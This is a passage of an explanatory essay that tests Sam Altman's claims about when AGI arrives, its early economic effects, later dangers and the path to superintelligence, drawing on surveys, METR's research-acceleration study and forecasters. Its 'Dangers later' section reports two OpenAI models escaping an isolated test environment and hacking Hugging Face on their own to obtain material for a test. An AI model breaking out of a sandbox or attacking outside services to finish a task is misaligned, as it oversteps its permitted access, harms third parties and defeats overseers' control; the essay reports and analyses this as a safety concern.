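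One objection is that researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and copying researchers does not produce more chips. Good ideas may also become harder to find. Aschenbrenner accepted that such bottlenecks would waste most of the extra effort, but he needed only about a tenfold speed-up from an enormously larger workforce. He also expected the automated researchers to get more out of each experiment, for example by testing ideas on small models first. His conclusion depends on how much of the work AI can take over, because any essential part still done by people, even a small one, will limit how fast the research can go.

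OpenAI had allowed for something similar in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even a transition that began slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. OpenAI considered a slower transition easier to make safe. Altman mentioned none of this in the AGI passage at DealBook. By "long", he could also have meant a great distance in ability, which AI might still cover in a short time. If so, he and Aschenbrenner do not disagree about the continuation.

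Mowshowitz also objected to a comparison Altman made in a later interview. In March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that AGI was like the transistor, a cheap component that spread into everything and gave no single company a lasting advantage. Mowshowitz replied that month that the comparison treats AGI as a fixed level of ability, at which one system is about as good as another. He saw no reason for AI to settle at such a level and thought the systems would probably keep improving. Even among systems of "roughly human" ability, he argued, it would matter a great deal which humans they resembled, because people differ enormously in what they can do.

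Mowshowitz's argument also applies to the DealBook remarks, because Altman compared AI to the transistor there too, according to the Vandavasi copy of Variety's report. The argument is stronger against that comparison than against the "long continuation", since Altman never said that progress would stop at AGI. Mowshowitz accepted that the first AGI-level product might come out without most people noticing or caring much, but he worried that people often ignore exponential growth until it is too late to act.

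## How the four claims have fared since

### Sooner

Most AI researchers did not expect AGI soon when Altman spoke at DealBook. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, and that forecast gave even odds by 2116. Both tests are stricter than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but AGI before 2030 would still have been early by the standards of the time.

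In August 2026 Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The Japanese site Ledge.ai reported the remark in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) and added that Astra, OpenAI's next model, already had the ability of an AI research intern.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

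Altman had used nearly those words the same week, when he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". That account comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a machine-written blog post and so a weak source for the exact wording. But he had not given up the idea. At a preview of Astra, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*). Later in September, an interviewer read him a definition close to the charter's, and he accepted it but warned against getting "too hung up" on whether a system qualifies (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

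Whether Altman was right about "sooner" depends on how AGI is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford made that case in 2023, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. If they are right, AGI already existed when Altman predicted it.

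The charter's definition is harder to meet. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI long before the companies did, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. Employers value speed highly, so this is a weak objection under the charter. A bigger obstacle is that a lot of paid work is physical. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Read literally, the charter probably rules Astra out, though people often apply it only to work done on a computer.

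The New York Times podcast notes define AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. By that definition, AGI has not arrived. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn well from far less text than today's models need. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Ben Thompson asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman thought it mattered only whether the whole system learns and adapts, even if it does so by writing notes to itself. He also recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment "that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

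OpenAI could settle the question under its own definition of AGI by publishing criteria and letting outsiders test a system on a broad sample of paid jobs, with clients judging the work without knowing who did it. The company had a commercial reason to do something like this while its Microsoft contract depended on AGI, but it has had none since April 2026.

### Small effects at first

Most workplaces had changed little by late 2026. A quarter of US businesses used AI, and the share was rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*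 (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

These surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small, and a firm that uses AI for one minor task counts as much as a firm that has reorganized around it. Gallup counts people, and its broader figure includes those who use AI only a few times a year, so the 16% is a better guide to how many have changed the way they work. McKinsey asks about results, which can lag behind use. A company may save its staff hours every week without increasing its profit, because the staff do other things with the time or competition forces prices down.

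Altman's explanation is still inertia. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he told the podcaster David Senra in August that he had wrongly expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this, since it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but it meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quoted him. He included himself among those slow to change, because he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, although he has Codex to do it for him. In the same month he was predicting AGI by the end of the year, so he presumably meant that the timelines for the economy were too ambitious.

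Low adoption supports the inertia argument only if AGI has arrived. If it has not, people may be making sensible use of a weaker tool, and the surveys don't show how they would respond to AGI. Even if Astra is AGI, the surveys were too early to show much about the response to it. McKinsey published its survey before Astra came out, and Gallup's figures are for the third quarter, which ended less than a month after the launch.

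Altman also gave Senra a second explanation, which fits badly with the first. He said AI has not had its "iPhone moment", meaning a product that changes how people use the technology, and he blamed this mostly on "a product failure". If that is the cause, one good product could end the delay quickly, whereas habits and institutions take longer to change.

AI has had much larger effects where people use the strongest systems. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Altman told Fortune he had not expected the result so soon. Then, on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography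 that protects the internet (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). AI already matters a lot by Altman's own test, which is whether it can do science, even if few people have noticed a difference in their own lives.

Work inside the laboratories has changed too. Aidan Clark of OpenAI said Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant role in supervising training, according to the report Siegler quoted. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers were becoming something like managers, supplying judgment and feedback while AI writes the code. These people have the best access to the technology and the fewest habits to overcome, so their experience may show how other offices will change. It may also be atypical, because software is unusually easy for a machine to write and check.

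Signs of disruption have also appeared outside the laboratories. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentioned thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines. But employers may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and thousands of jobs is a small number in the US economy.

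If AGI arrived with Astra, Altman's prediction about its first couple of years cannot be confirmed or refuted before late 2028. A fair test would require agreeing on the starting date now and then tracking employment and output in the occupations AI can do best.

### Dangers later

OpenAI had a serious accident before it spoke of an AGI era. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. ABC News reported that the models had attacked Hugging Face on their own, because it might hold material they needed to complete the test.

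The break-in was an early, small-scale case of a danger that people usually associate with superintelligence. Researchers have long worried that a capable system with a harmless goal might escape human control and take whatever helps it reach that goal. Here the models that did so were ones OpenAI had not called AGI. The harm was far smaller than the existential catastrophe OpenAI had warned of in 2023, and one accident does not refute Altman, who had allowed that some dangers might come early.

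Misuse is a separate danger that also arose before AGI. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against releasing its Mythos model because people could have used it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet, according to ABC News. A model can be dangerous if it is very good at one dangerous job, even if it is not better than people at most jobs, so there was never much reason to expect the serious risks to appear only with AGI.

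Altman's tone changed over these months. In October 2025 he wanted careful safety testing only for "extremely superhuman" models. In September 2026 he told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that safety work would set OpenAI's pace from then on. He described the escape as the company's biggest single wake-up call. Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Altman also said the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it.

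Altman did not renounce his earlier optimism, telling Axios that he didn't want to "go too doomer" and that AI had so far gone better than people had expected. He based his call for caution on how fast the models were improving and warned against reading too much into the Hugging Face break-in. That is reasonable, but it is also a concession. If rapid progress alone justifies slowing down, then the time for caution came at about the AGI moment, whatever one thinks of the break-in.

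Whether the accident came before or after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. It came about two months before AGI by Brockman's dating but several years after by Agüera y Arcas's, which would fit Altman's claim. A public record of serious accidents, including the abilities of the system involved in each, would let people compare danger with capability directly, without using the term AGI. Altman told Fortune that companies should report and investigate such accidents more openly. For now, the public depends largely on what each company chooses to disclose.

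### A long continuation

Nobody can yet measure the time from AGI to superintelligence, but researchers can check whether AI has started to speed up AI research, which would shorten it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

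METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relayed two possible reasons for the lower all-developer figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

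According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

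Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

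A doubled pace would not by itself make the transition from AGI to superintelligence short. If it would have taken eight years before, it would now take four. Aschenbrenner's argument for a much faster transition required roughly a tenfold speed-up. The comparison is rough, because his figure was for better algorithms alone and METR's is for improvement from all sources, but Anthropic is probably still well short of what he described. Whether the acceleration causes further acceleration matters more.

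METR's other evidence points to fast growth in AI capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026. These are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and much research is messier.

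Forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought their predicted dates forward during 2026. Early in the year, they were tracking when AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the November update, all the group's forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

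Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that AI will take over the hard parts of research as easily as it took over the easy ones. Sanders noted that many researchers still doubt that a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

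Altman has changed his view of how to respond to AI progress more than his view of its speed. In *The Gentle Singularity* he had already written that "the takeoff has started" and that AI tools helping researchers were "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also considered the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. But he expected this to feel "impressive but manageable" to live through, because "the singularity happens bit by bit" and people get used to each advance. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. His plan was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

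In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on the podcast Relentless that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and called it "hugely positive". But in an a16z interview released on 6 December, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", an earlier stage. He uses the word too loosely for anyone to date the continuation by it.

The a16z interview differs from the essay on a more important point. Altman said he was not very confident that developers could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for people. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", and thought governments would have to cap how intelligent AI becomes relative to people so that people can still understand it and predict what comes next. Sanders reported that Altman found this hard to accept as a "natural-born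 tech accelerationist". Altman did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

At DealBook, Altman forecast a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. By December 2026 he was asking governments to help bring it about. If they do, the continuation may turn out to be long, but only because people acted on the fear that it would be short. If they don't, the forecast can be judged by how much time passes between a system that meets the charter's definition of AGI and one that meets Altman's 2025 test for superintelligence, which is whether it could run a country better than any person. Further assessments like METR's, at more than one laboratory and with fewer redactions, would show sooner whether that time is likely to be months or years.
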